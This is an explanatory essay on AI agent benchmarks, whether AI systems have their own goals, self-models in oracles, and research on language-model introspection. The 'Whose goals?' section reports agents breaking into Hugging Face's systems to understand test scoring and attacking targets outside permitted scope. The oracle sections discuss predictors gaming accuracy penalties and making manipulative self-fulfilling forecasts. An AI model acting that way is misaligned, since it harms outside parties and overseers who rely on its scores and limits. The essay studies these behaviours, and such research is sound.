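In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the score to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 turned some games into algebra by writing its own equations for reflections. It also solved five games no model had solved before.

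According to the same article, Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It did well on a puzzle with common rules but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. We would expect these results if part of the ARC-AGI-3 gain came from training on similar puzzles, but two puzzles are too few to establish that.

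In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with the two harnesses mentioned earlier. The Standard harness, the same for every company's model, keeps only the model's own notes. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published the results for each setting of how much Astra reasons before it replies:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
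|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning switched off (bottom row), Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. Changing the reasoning setting shifts the Provider Adapter score by about three points, while switching harness shifts it by 36 to 80 points.

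So Astra's weaker results on the Standard harness mostly reflect what it carried from one move to the next, rather than how long it thought about each one. When it won, it could still have reasoned in its visible replies. It is unclear why the Provider Adapter helped so much when there should have been little or no hidden reasoning to keep. ARC Prize changed several things at once, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of compaction.

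The right score to use depends on the question. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still eight times Sol's score. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win with only its own notes. But the human testers didn't forget their thoughts after every move, so the Provider Adapter seems closer to how people played.

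The official scores, all on games that ARC Prize keeps from the public, are below, with the results on providers' settings where they exist.

| Model | Standard harness | With provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (easier public games) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

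A model with a blank in the last column might still do well. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

On the Provider Adapter, Astra at its maximum setting used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won. In this harness, Astra kept compressed notes on where things were and what to do next. In another harness that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it built separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, plus one that compared its predictions with what happened, which is the kind of checking that Opus 4.7 failed to do.

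But Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if it covered the 55 games in the set once. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 if they completed it.

These results are strong evidence that Astra can explore an unfamiliar game, work out its rules and win efficiently. As with Opus 5, outsiders don't know how much Astra practised on similar games. The private games were designed to differ from the public ones, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation, but practice at this type of puzzle is still a possible one. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike much of the real world. Because Astra scored 99.9%, the test can hardly distinguish between later models that use the same kind of harness.

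### From games to work

OSWorld 2.0 is closer to ordinary work because the agent has to operate computer programs to complete office and similar tasks. On the offline part of the benchmark, OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75.

Sol did almost as well as Astra at computer work, though it scored only 7.8% on the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, compared with Astra's 62.7%. Its poor score on those games didn't mean that it couldn't act. Skill at acting seems to vary with the task, just as skill at answering does.

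The OSWorld figures also include partial credit. An agent that did 73% of every task and finished none would score about the same as one that finished 73% of the tasks and made no progress on the rest. If the tasks were to book flights, only the second agent would have booked any.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and finds the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. METR's later measurements give about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

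These hours measure how long the work takes a person, not how long the model runs, and the model isn't necessarily reliable on tasks that long. If failures came at a steady rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes.

The measurements have become less certain as the time horizons have grown. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

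Opus 4.6 could complete half of the METR tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, yet it scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 games that untrained people typically finish in eight minutes, so the difference can't be due to length. METR's tasks come with instructions, resemble work that was common in the model's training, and often let an agent test its code and fix it. The ARC-AGI-3 games offer none of these advantages, and the harness made them harder by limiting what the model could remember.

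Research is a harder test because nobody knows the answer in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly.

Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be strict judges of other people's work on their own research question. But the result fits the pattern in the other tests. An agent can tell whether its code runs, and can keep trying until it does. It gets no such signal when it chooses the wrong experiment or draws too strong a conclusion, so those mistakes are more likely to remain in the finished work.

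### Whose goals?

All of this evidence concerns goals that people supplied. ARC Prize describes its games as a test of goal-setting, but it tells the model that its goal is to win. The model has to work out what counts as winning, which is a real ability, but it doesn't choose winning as its goal. Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents with many goals also starts from goals that someone else has set.

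An agent given a goal will often adopt smaller ones that nobody mentioned. To move a meeting, it may first need to find out when everyone is free. Pursuing these sub-goals can go badly wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. Nobody had asked them to, but it helped with their task, or at least with their score on it.

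OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and checks whether it attacks anything outside the permitted target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. But an early version of Astra did worse than Sol in a simulation run by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to another TNW report, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With its cyber safeguards off, Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. So Astra's 0% in OpenAI's test doesn't carry over to every situation.

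Neither test shows that a model has goals of its own. An agent that exceeds its instructions may be pursuing the assigned goal by forbidden means. To find a goal that belongs to the system, researchers would have to vary the assigned task and see which behaviour stays the same. If an agent tried to copy its own files to another computer whether it was playing a game, summarising a contract or doing nothing in particular, and kept trying when this lowered its score, a lasting goal would explain its behaviour much better than the assigned tasks would.

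Training could produce such a goal without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning rewards high scores on many tasks, so a model might learn to look for the scoring system wherever it is. If it did this in unrelated tasks, even where no score existed and the instructions forbade it, it would be hard to distinguish a bad habit from a goal. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to test for this behaviour in such tasks, but we can't tell from a single incident within a scored test whether the cause was a habit or a goal.

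## Does a question-answering system need a model of itself?

Unlike the boiling point of ethanol, the answer to "Will you get the next problem right?" depends on which system is answering. A system could use four kinds of information about itself:

1. Confidence: an estimate of whether a particular answer is right.
2. Self-description: stored facts about what kind of system it is, such as who built it and when its training data ends.
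3. Self-prediction: the ability to predict what it would do in a given situation.
4. Self-access: access to its current internal states, such as which answers it is considering.

Self-models come in grades, and a system can have one grade without the next. Watson estimated its confidence in its answers but had no description of itself. A bank's chatbot may store the fact that it can't open accounts and use it to decline such requests, but have no way to predict how it would respond to a badly spelled question.

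People can predict their own behaviour without introspection. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) discusses Professor Procrastinate, who predicts that he won't write a review, despite having strong reason to, because he always puts things off. A colleague who knew his record could make the same prediction, so it needn't depend on anything going on in his mind at the time. Similarly, a program could predict its answers from a log of its past ones without examining its own internal state.

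The four grades aren't strictly ordered. A laptop that slows down when its processor gets hot has a very basic form of self-access but none of the other three grades.

### An oracle that doesn't know it exists

In AI safety research, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a July 2019 LessWrong post by Steven Byrnes, proposes an oracle with no concept of itself. Byrnes was new to the field and described the post as brainstorming. The system would learn by predicting hidden parts of a huge dataset, such as the whole internet. It would build a detailed model of the world, but nothing in that model would have a label like "me" or "my actions".

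Suppose the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It might learn from news stories that this computer hosts an AI project, and even read the project's source code. It could then predict what that AI would do, just as it predicts everything else, without concluding that it *is* that AI.

People are occasionally in this position. The philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was that shopper. His beliefs about the shopper were true all along, but they didn't lead him to check his own trolley until he knew they were about him. Similarly, the oracle could describe and predict a good deal about itself without recognising that it was the subject. It could answer "Will the AI in Mexico solve this problem?" but not "Will you solve this problem?", because it wouldn't know that it was the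 AI in Mexico.

Byrnes wanted such a system for safety. He argued that an oracle can't plan to manipulate the people who read its output if it doesn't know it has any. To find a cure for cancer, for example, separate software would search the oracle's world model for the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. People would then try the treatment described in that scenario.

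Suppose someone asks a famous oracle to describe how a cure is likely to be found. The most likely scenario may be that scientists ask the oracle. It can't predict its own answer by simulating itself perfectly, because the simulation would have to contain another simulation, and so on forever. Byrnes suggested asking instead for a scenario in which people without access to AI oracles find the cure.

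One commenter doubted that anyone knew how to build a self-unaware system. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a large language model might learn that it affects the world whether or not its developers wanted it to. Byrnes did not have a way to prevent this, and he conceded that one of his three examples of a self-unaware system was wrong.

One reader questioned whether self-unawareness would make an oracle safe, pointing out in the comments on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* that evolution has no self-model but has produced organisms that are very good at surviving. Byrnes replied that evolution keeps whatever happens to work, while his oracle would have no such feedback. But people might provide that feedback by shutting down oracles that make unwelcome predictions. The remaining oracles would then tend to make welcome predictions, even though no oracle represents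 this fact.

Another commenter argued that the danger comes from choosing outputs for their predicted consequences. A system that did this would be dangerous whether or not it stored the sentence "I am running on this computer", and storing that sentence wouldn't make a system do it. This seems right, so removing the self-model wouldn't by itself make an oracle safe.

Byrnes soon changed his mind. The following month, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, he called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" for a safe oracle. He also thought it might make the system worse at modelling the world, because knowing how you came to believe something is useful. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), he called the term "self-awareness" his "first and biggest mistake".

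His real aim had been to rule out computation that happens because of its expected effects on the outside world. He now imagined a network that predicts each frame of a video and also has to predict its own activations from the frame before. Such a network might learn a lot about its own workings without trying to change anything.

### When an answer changes the outcome

An oracle's answers can affect the world whether or not it has a self-model. EBSCO's *Self-fulfilling prophecy* traces the concept to the sociologist Robert Merton, who described in 1948 how a false belief can lead people to act in ways that make it true. His best-known example was a run on a sound bank.

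Suppose an oracle announces that the chance of a bank run is p, and that this frightens some customers into withdrawing their money. The true chance is then 0.1 + 0.8p. An oracle that ignores its own influence says 0.1, which raises the true chance to 0.18. If it says 0.18 instead, the true chance becomes 0.244. The only announcement that comes out right is the one that satisfies:

p = 0.1 + 0.8p

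This gives p = 0.5.

Finding 0.5 doesn't require a self-model if there is enough feedback. With many similar banks, a spreadsheet could serve as the oracle by announcing each week the proportion that had a run the week before. Its announcements would be about 0.1, 0.18, 0.244 and so on, each closing a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5, and would reach 0.495 after 20 updates.

Feedback doesn't always work so smoothly. Suppose an oracle forecasts the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge each week, and drivers avoid the bridge when a jam seems likely, so that a forecast of p makes the true chance 1 − p. If the oracle starts at 0.1 and always forecasts last week's true chance, its forecasts will alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. If it instead moved only halfway from its last forecast towards last week's true chance, it would reach 0.5 in one step and stay there.

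Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is a story about a machine that can make predictions on almost any subject. A mathematician warns that the machine's learning algorithm may cycle without ever settling on a self-fulfilling prophecy. An engineer worries that if the machine takes its own prediction into account, it may end up calculating the probability of an event given that the event happens, which is always 100%.

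In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, Maxwell (2019) doubts that this would happen, because the machine can't know its prediction before it has made it. He expects the machine to model itself like any other object by default. Demski replied that a machine can arrive at self-fulfilling predictions without looking for them. If someone often does what the machine predicts, their habits will become more regular, which makes the next prediction more accurate and the habits more regular still.

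Even with only one chance and no feedback, the oracle can solve the equation without knowing its answer in advance. But it has to represent how customers react to the forecast, and something has to connect "the forecast" with the oracle's own output. That connection could be a piece of self-description, or the person asking could supply it with the question "What number would be correct if someone announced it?" In the second case, the oracle needs no self-model.

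An oracle that tries to be accurate may avoid forecasting 0.5. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) warns that evaluating oracles on accuracy gives them an incentive to make the world more predictable. We can see this in the bank example by counting a run as 1 and no run as 0, and penalising the oracle by the squared difference between its forecast and the result.

| Announced chance | True chance | Average penalty |
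|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The self-consistent forecast gets the highest penalty, because a 50% event is the hardest to predict. An oracle that minimized its penalty would announce that a run was either impossible or certain, and announcing that it was certain would cause a run nine times out of ten.

The oracle doesn't need a self-model for this either. If developers trained it by trial and error and kept whichever announcements scored best, it could learn to say 0 or 1 without representing why they worked. Ordinary training on predictions only moves each forecast towards what happened, which leads to 0.5. A commenter on Byrnes's *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* says that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network's parameters, generally drifts towards self-fulfilling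 predictions but doesn't search for the most accurate of them. When a model trains on text that people have already written, its predictions can't affect the answers.

Feedback can also distort a system's predictions. In an example from Byrnes, people secretly watch a system's stock predictions, buying when it predicts a rise and doing nothing when it predicts a fall. Their buying makes the predicted rises come true, while the predicted falls often don't happen, so the system gradually stops predicting falls.

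Even a medical test can make a self-fulfilling prediction. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients who the test predicts will die, those patients may die even when the test was wrong. BMJ's *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (2021) points out that hospitals then can't use the outcomes to find the false positives.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to stop a system's answers from affecting the outcomes it is trained to predict. In his "counterfactual oracle", software sometimes hides the answer from everyone, and training uses only those cases. The oracle therefore learns to predict what would happen if nobody heard its answer. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) explains that a simple sequence predictor can do this without a goal. It doesn't need a self-model either, because the software hides the answers.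 But its forecasts only apply when nobody hears them. If the chance of a bank run is 0.1 when nobody hears a forecast, the oracle will give 0.1, which will be wrong as soon as the public hears it.

### When training rewards self-knowledge

Training may produce a self-model even if the task doesn't require one. Training changes a model in whatever ways improve its score, so if self-knowledge leads to better answers, the model may acquire it without anyone intending this.

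Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, made a stronger argument in reply to Maxwell. If a predictor's training data contains enough information about the predictor, it will have to model itself. It could store a separate description of how it makes predictions, but it would be simpler to reuse the process that already makes them. Since training tends to favour simple solutions, Hubinger expects the predictor's model of itself to merge with the predictor.

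Maxwell objected that most training data isn't about the model being trained, and that a system doesn't understand its own workings just by having them, much as people have brains but still have to study neuroscience. His objection is strongest for a model trained only on older human writing. Newer training data can include a lot of text by and about AI systems, so training rewards a model for predicting how such systems behave. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) singles out predicting other AI systems' output as a major safety concern. Still, most of that text comes from earlier models, so a system could learn to predict it without learning which system it is.

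The strength of the pressure depends on the task, and often something simpler than a self-model will do.

| Task | Most useful grade | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with no penalty for mistakes | None | |
| Questions about AI systems in general | None | |
| Deciding when to abstain | Confidence | A list of topics to avoid |
| Deciding whether to use a tool | Confidence and self-description | A rule such as "always use the calculator" |
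| Planning a long answer | Self-prediction | A habit from training |
| "Who built you?" | Self-description | A memorised reply |
| "Would you get this right?" | Self-prediction | Trying it and checking the answer |
| "Which answers are you considering now?" | Self-access | A plausible guess |

Whether training rewards confidence estimates depends on how the scoring treats wrong answers. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of 40 others. If it answers everything, it will get about 66 right and 34 wrong. If it can tell the two groups apart and answers only the first 60, it will get about 54 right and 6 wrong.

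If a right answer earns one mark and a wrong answer loses three, answering every question scores −36 and abstaining on the hard ones scores 36. Without the penalty, the scores are 66 and 54, so abstaining lowers the score by 12 marks. A developer who trains a model on ordinary exam scores therefore rewards it for guessing, even if it can predict very well when it is likely to be wrong.

To decide whether to answer some questions, a model needs facts about itself as well as its confidence in an answer. If someone asks who won yesterday's football match, a model may assign a high probability to one team's name, but it should still abstain or search the web because its training data ended before the match.

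Looking ahead helps a system write long answers. Byrnes notes that to choose between "a" and "an" after "I bought", a system has to anticipate the word that follows the article. When the system is writing the sentence itself, it is predicting its own output in a small way. Such self-prediction matters more in a proof. Suppose a model completes a short, elegant method correctly 30% of the time and a long, tedious one 80% of the time. It may choose the elegant method and usually fail if it imitates expert mathematicians, but it will choose the tedious one if it can predict its own performance.

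But reinforcement learning could make the tedious method a habit. As with the robot that always pushed the door, making the best choice doesn't show whether the system estimates how well each option works. To find out, researchers could improve the model's skill at the elegant method and show it the results of a few attempts. A model that predicts its own success should then switch to the elegant method, while one with only a habit would keep using the tedious one until further training changed the habit.

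A model usually needs little self-description to use tools, because the harness can list the available tools in the model's instructions. The model still has to judge whether it needs them. It may be able to multiply 12 × 12 on its own, but it should use a calculator to multiply two eight-digit numbers. Self-prediction also helps over a long task. For example, an agent that predicted it would lose its private reasoning after each move would write itself fuller notes.

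Self-access is the hardest grade to justify as a requirement for answering questions. A person interrupted during a long calculation has to remember how far they got, but a language model can usually find this in the text it has already written. It needs self-access only when the answer depends on a current state that the text doesn't reveal. For example, a user might ask a system to pick a number silently and then ask whether the number is even. The system could answer "yes" without having picked a number, and nobody reading the conversation could tell.

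## What do language models know about themselves?

When researchers asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it listed six steps, including jotting down phrases, picturing the elephants on the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times. Gemini had no way to read aloud. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) conclude that it was imitating the way people write about writing.

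Language models learn from a huge amount of text in which people describe what they think, feel and remember. A model can therefore produce a convincing description of an inner state whether or not it has that state.

### When a self-report counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan propose two conditions: a model's report must describe an internal state accurately, and a causal process must link that state to the report. The story about the poem fails because imitation explains it better than any such link.

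They think a model can meet both conditions when it estimates its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The model has no direct access to this setting. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%. At a temperature of 1, the software picks the first token 80% of the time. At 0.5, the odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, so it picks the first token 94% of the time. At 1.5, the odds shrink to about 2.5 to 1, so it picks the first token 72% of the time.

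The researchers asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and answered "HIGH". (These are illustrations, and the model sometimes got it wrong.)

The sampling temperature caused the answer, but only through text that anyone could read, so another model could make the same guess from the same sentence.

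Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets stricter conditions. Besides accuracy and a causal link, he requires that the model could not have inferred the state from its own earlier output, and that the report comes from a representation of the state, not just from the state itself. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may write "I am thinking about love" only because the stimulation makes "love" a likely next word. The report would be correct, but the model would not have represented its own state beforehand. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

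### Confidence

A system is calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies. For example, about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

Pretraining encourages calibration in predicting the next token. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a certain token comes next 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.61 for a model that gives it 70%, 0.69 for one that gives it 50%, and 0.76 for one that gives it 90%.

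When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to an answer's letter can serve as a measure of its confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated when the options were in the right format. They also trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they knew the answer.

Calibration can be nearly useless on its own. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. A confidence estimate may also reflect the question rather than the system. Obscure questions are hard for most systems, so a model could predict its own mistakes fairly well by judging how obscure each question is.

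One way to separate general intelligence from self-modelling is to train a second model to predict which questions the first will get right. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) reports that Kadavath's team tried this on models at about the level of GPT-3. The results were mixed but mostly favoured self-prediction, which suggests that confidence reflected something about the models themselves as well as the difficulty of the question. Current models are far more capable, so the 2022 figures are a poor guide to their calibration.

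Lindsey describes an earlier case study that found a possible source of confident errors. In the model it examined, the mechanism for recognising a person or thing seemed to work separately from the one that retrieved facts about them. A name could therefore seem familiar even if the model had few facts to retrieve. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that people's judgments of what they have memorised can similarly depend on how familiar the material seems.

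### Facts about itself

Self-description is the easiest kind of self-knowledge to supply from outside the model. If GPT-4o correctly gives its name and developer, that is probably because OpenAI put these facts in its training data or instructions.

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. Comșa and Shanahan report that models scored above chance but far below human level. According to Lindsey, several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were fairly good at predicting their own outputs, but all the models were barely above chance at predicting which of two equally valid rules they would follow. For example, "1, 2" could continue with 3, by adding one, or with 4, by doubling. Developers have long since replaced the models that produced these results.

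A model can also store a fact about itself and fail to use it. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 directly, it answered that it was a large language model. It also stated that "traditional language models" have a temperature setting. But when they asked it to estimate its own temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one.

In "Tell me about yourself", Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could describe behaviors that their training examples showed but never stated. They fine-tuned models, or trained them further, on examples of particular behaviors. A model that had learned to take risks described itself as risk-seeking, and one that had learned to write insecure code reported that its code was insecure.

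Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) suggest a simpler explanation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Pretraining text may already link insecure code with people's descriptions of it, so training on the code could make those descriptions more likely without the model examining itself.

Plunkett and colleagues largely avoided this problem by using random preferences. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices using random weights for different attributes, such as caring three times as much about a flat's light as about its size. The models could then report their weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have learned them from existing text. But Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored this knowledge during training rather than observing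 their decisions as they made them.

### Predicting its own answers

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For instance, they might ask a model what the second character of its reply would be if it were given a certain sentence to complete. They then gave the model that sentence in a separate conversation and checked whether the prediction was right. The model had to make its prediction without writing out any reasoning first.

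At first, models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common reply. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

That improvement could have come entirely from patterns in the examples. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If those patterns explained all of the improvement, the second model should have done as well as the first.

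| Model whose replies were predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted itself better than the other could, so the result can't be due to one of them being more capable. Giving GPT-4o more than 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour hardly improved its predictions. But GPT-3.5, an older model, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

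Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of a Claude model's replies, with no hypothetical questions in the training data. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a stored list of its old habits, its predictions wouldn't have shifted in this way.

"Looking Inward" suggests that a model may predict its own behaviour by simulating its reply. To predict the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", it might internally compute "Fuji" and extract the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict the length of a reply or the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a model can't compute a whole review internally before it writes the first word.

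If this is right, the model predicts its own answers by computing them, without necessarily representing itself. A faulty calculator with a button that shows only the last digit of its answer would "predict" that digit of its wrong answers better than any working calculator could, even though it has no self-model.

The advantage also disappeared on a more useful question, whether Llama would be influenced by hints or by follow-ups such as "Are you sure?" Users often ask this, and models sometimes change their answers in response. After training to predict this influence, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. The main training didn't bring broader self-knowledge either. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, it improved performance on a task about predicting tokens, which resembled the training, but not on most of the other tasks.

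### Self-knowledge or resemblance?

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and this alone could help it predict itself. Similarly, someone who shares your background may predict your vote better than a stranger could, without any access to your thoughts. To find out whether a model has special access to itself, researchers need to compare it with a nearly identical model.

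Song and colleagues did this with 21 openly available models, including versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. They tested which sentence each model preferred in pairs such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". They measured this directly by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences, and indirectly by asking it questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?"

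If a model uses its own probabilities to answer, its answers should match them better than they match those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. It included random sequences of words, which had no correct next word. The result also held among the largest models.

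The models still answered most of the grammar questions correctly, and the largest ones did better when asked than when the researchers compared the models' probabilities. So a model can answer questions about English well without showing special access to the probabilities that produce its own English.

However, the questions were about English, not the model. Suppose a model tends to write "The keys is here" but can identify this as ungrammatical. If someone asks whether that or "The keys are here" is better, it should choose the second, even though it assigns the first a higher probability. A mismatch between its answers and its probabilities therefore doesn't show that the model would be wrong about itself.

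For this reason, and because Song and colleagues used models without special training, their result doesn't directly contradict Binder's. To decide between resemblance and special access, researchers could repeat Binder's experiment with two models that differ only in their random starting numbers. If each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, resemblance would be a poor explanation.

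### Injecting a concept

To test a report about a current internal state, researchers need to know what the state is. Lindsey's solution is to create one:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract the average activations for other words, which leaves a pattern associated with bread.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into its network. Ask whether it notices one and, if so, what it is about.
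3. Add the pattern to the activations at one layer of the network while the model responds. In control trials, leave the activations alone.
4. Count a success only if the reply makes sense, reports an injected thought, and identifies the right concept. The model must also report the thought before it writes the word, since otherwise it could have noticed the word in its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best layer and strength. None of the production Claude models, the versions released to users, reported an injected thought in 100 control trials. They could still do so occasionally, since a model that gives false alarms 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of giving none in 100 trials.

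The model failed in several ways. It usually did not detect a weak injection. After a strong one, it wrote about the concept instead of answering the question, or produced nonsense. Sometimes it reported detecting nothing even though the concept affected its reply. After an injection of "ocean", for instance, it answered that it detected no injected thought and that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

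The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one. But only two of its 50 replies with an injection suggested that it had recognised the concept.

An injection might simply make the model more likely to answer yes. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was normally no, and the model didn't say yes more often. He also tried a version in which the model could talk about any concept if it noticed nothing, so it could mention the word without claiming to detect an injection. It still detected 18% of injections.

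In another experiment, Lindsey asked a model to say what word came to mind as it read a sentence, but he put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in its reply. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If he had injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to say it had meant to. Injecting the pattern after the reply didn't have the same effect.

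This experiment is closer than the first to the case of a model that silently picks a number. The conversation was the same with or without the injection, so the change in the answer must have come from the earlier internal state. However, the model sometimes also invented a reason for choosing the word, so part of a report can depend on a real internal state even when the explanation given with it is made up.

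Lindsey cautions against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from these results. The results might be evidence of access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and reporting, but they don't directly bear on whether there is anything it is like to be the model. Comșa and Shanahan similarly distinguish the process of reporting on a state from any experience that goes with it.

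### What the reports track

Other researchers have since reproduced the basic effect in models whose inner workings anyone can examine. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that Google's Gemma 3 27B detects a modest share of injections with no false alarms. It traces this ability to a two-stage mechanism. Certain features of the network lead the model to answer "No" by default, and an injection activates other features that suppress the first set.

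It also finds evidence against a simple bias towards "yes". For 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both the difference between the two concepts' patterns and the reverse of that difference. If detection depended on a single direction in the activations, reversing a pattern that pushed the model towards "yes" would push it towards "no".

Singh and colleagues question what the model is detecting. In Lindsey's first experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone but put a strange instruction in the prompt, telling the model it was obsessed with a certain concept.

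Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the original test, but they often labelled the strange prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added "textual manipulation" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly reported that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed the harder test. The researchers couldn't test the Claude models, because only Anthropic can alter their activations.

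This is good evidence that these models weren't recognising injections as injections, but it doesn't show that they had no access to their internal states. The text was the same in injection trials as in ordinary trials, so successful detection must have depended on a difference inside the network. A person can likewise notice that they are dizzy without knowing whether a drug or a spinning chair caused it.

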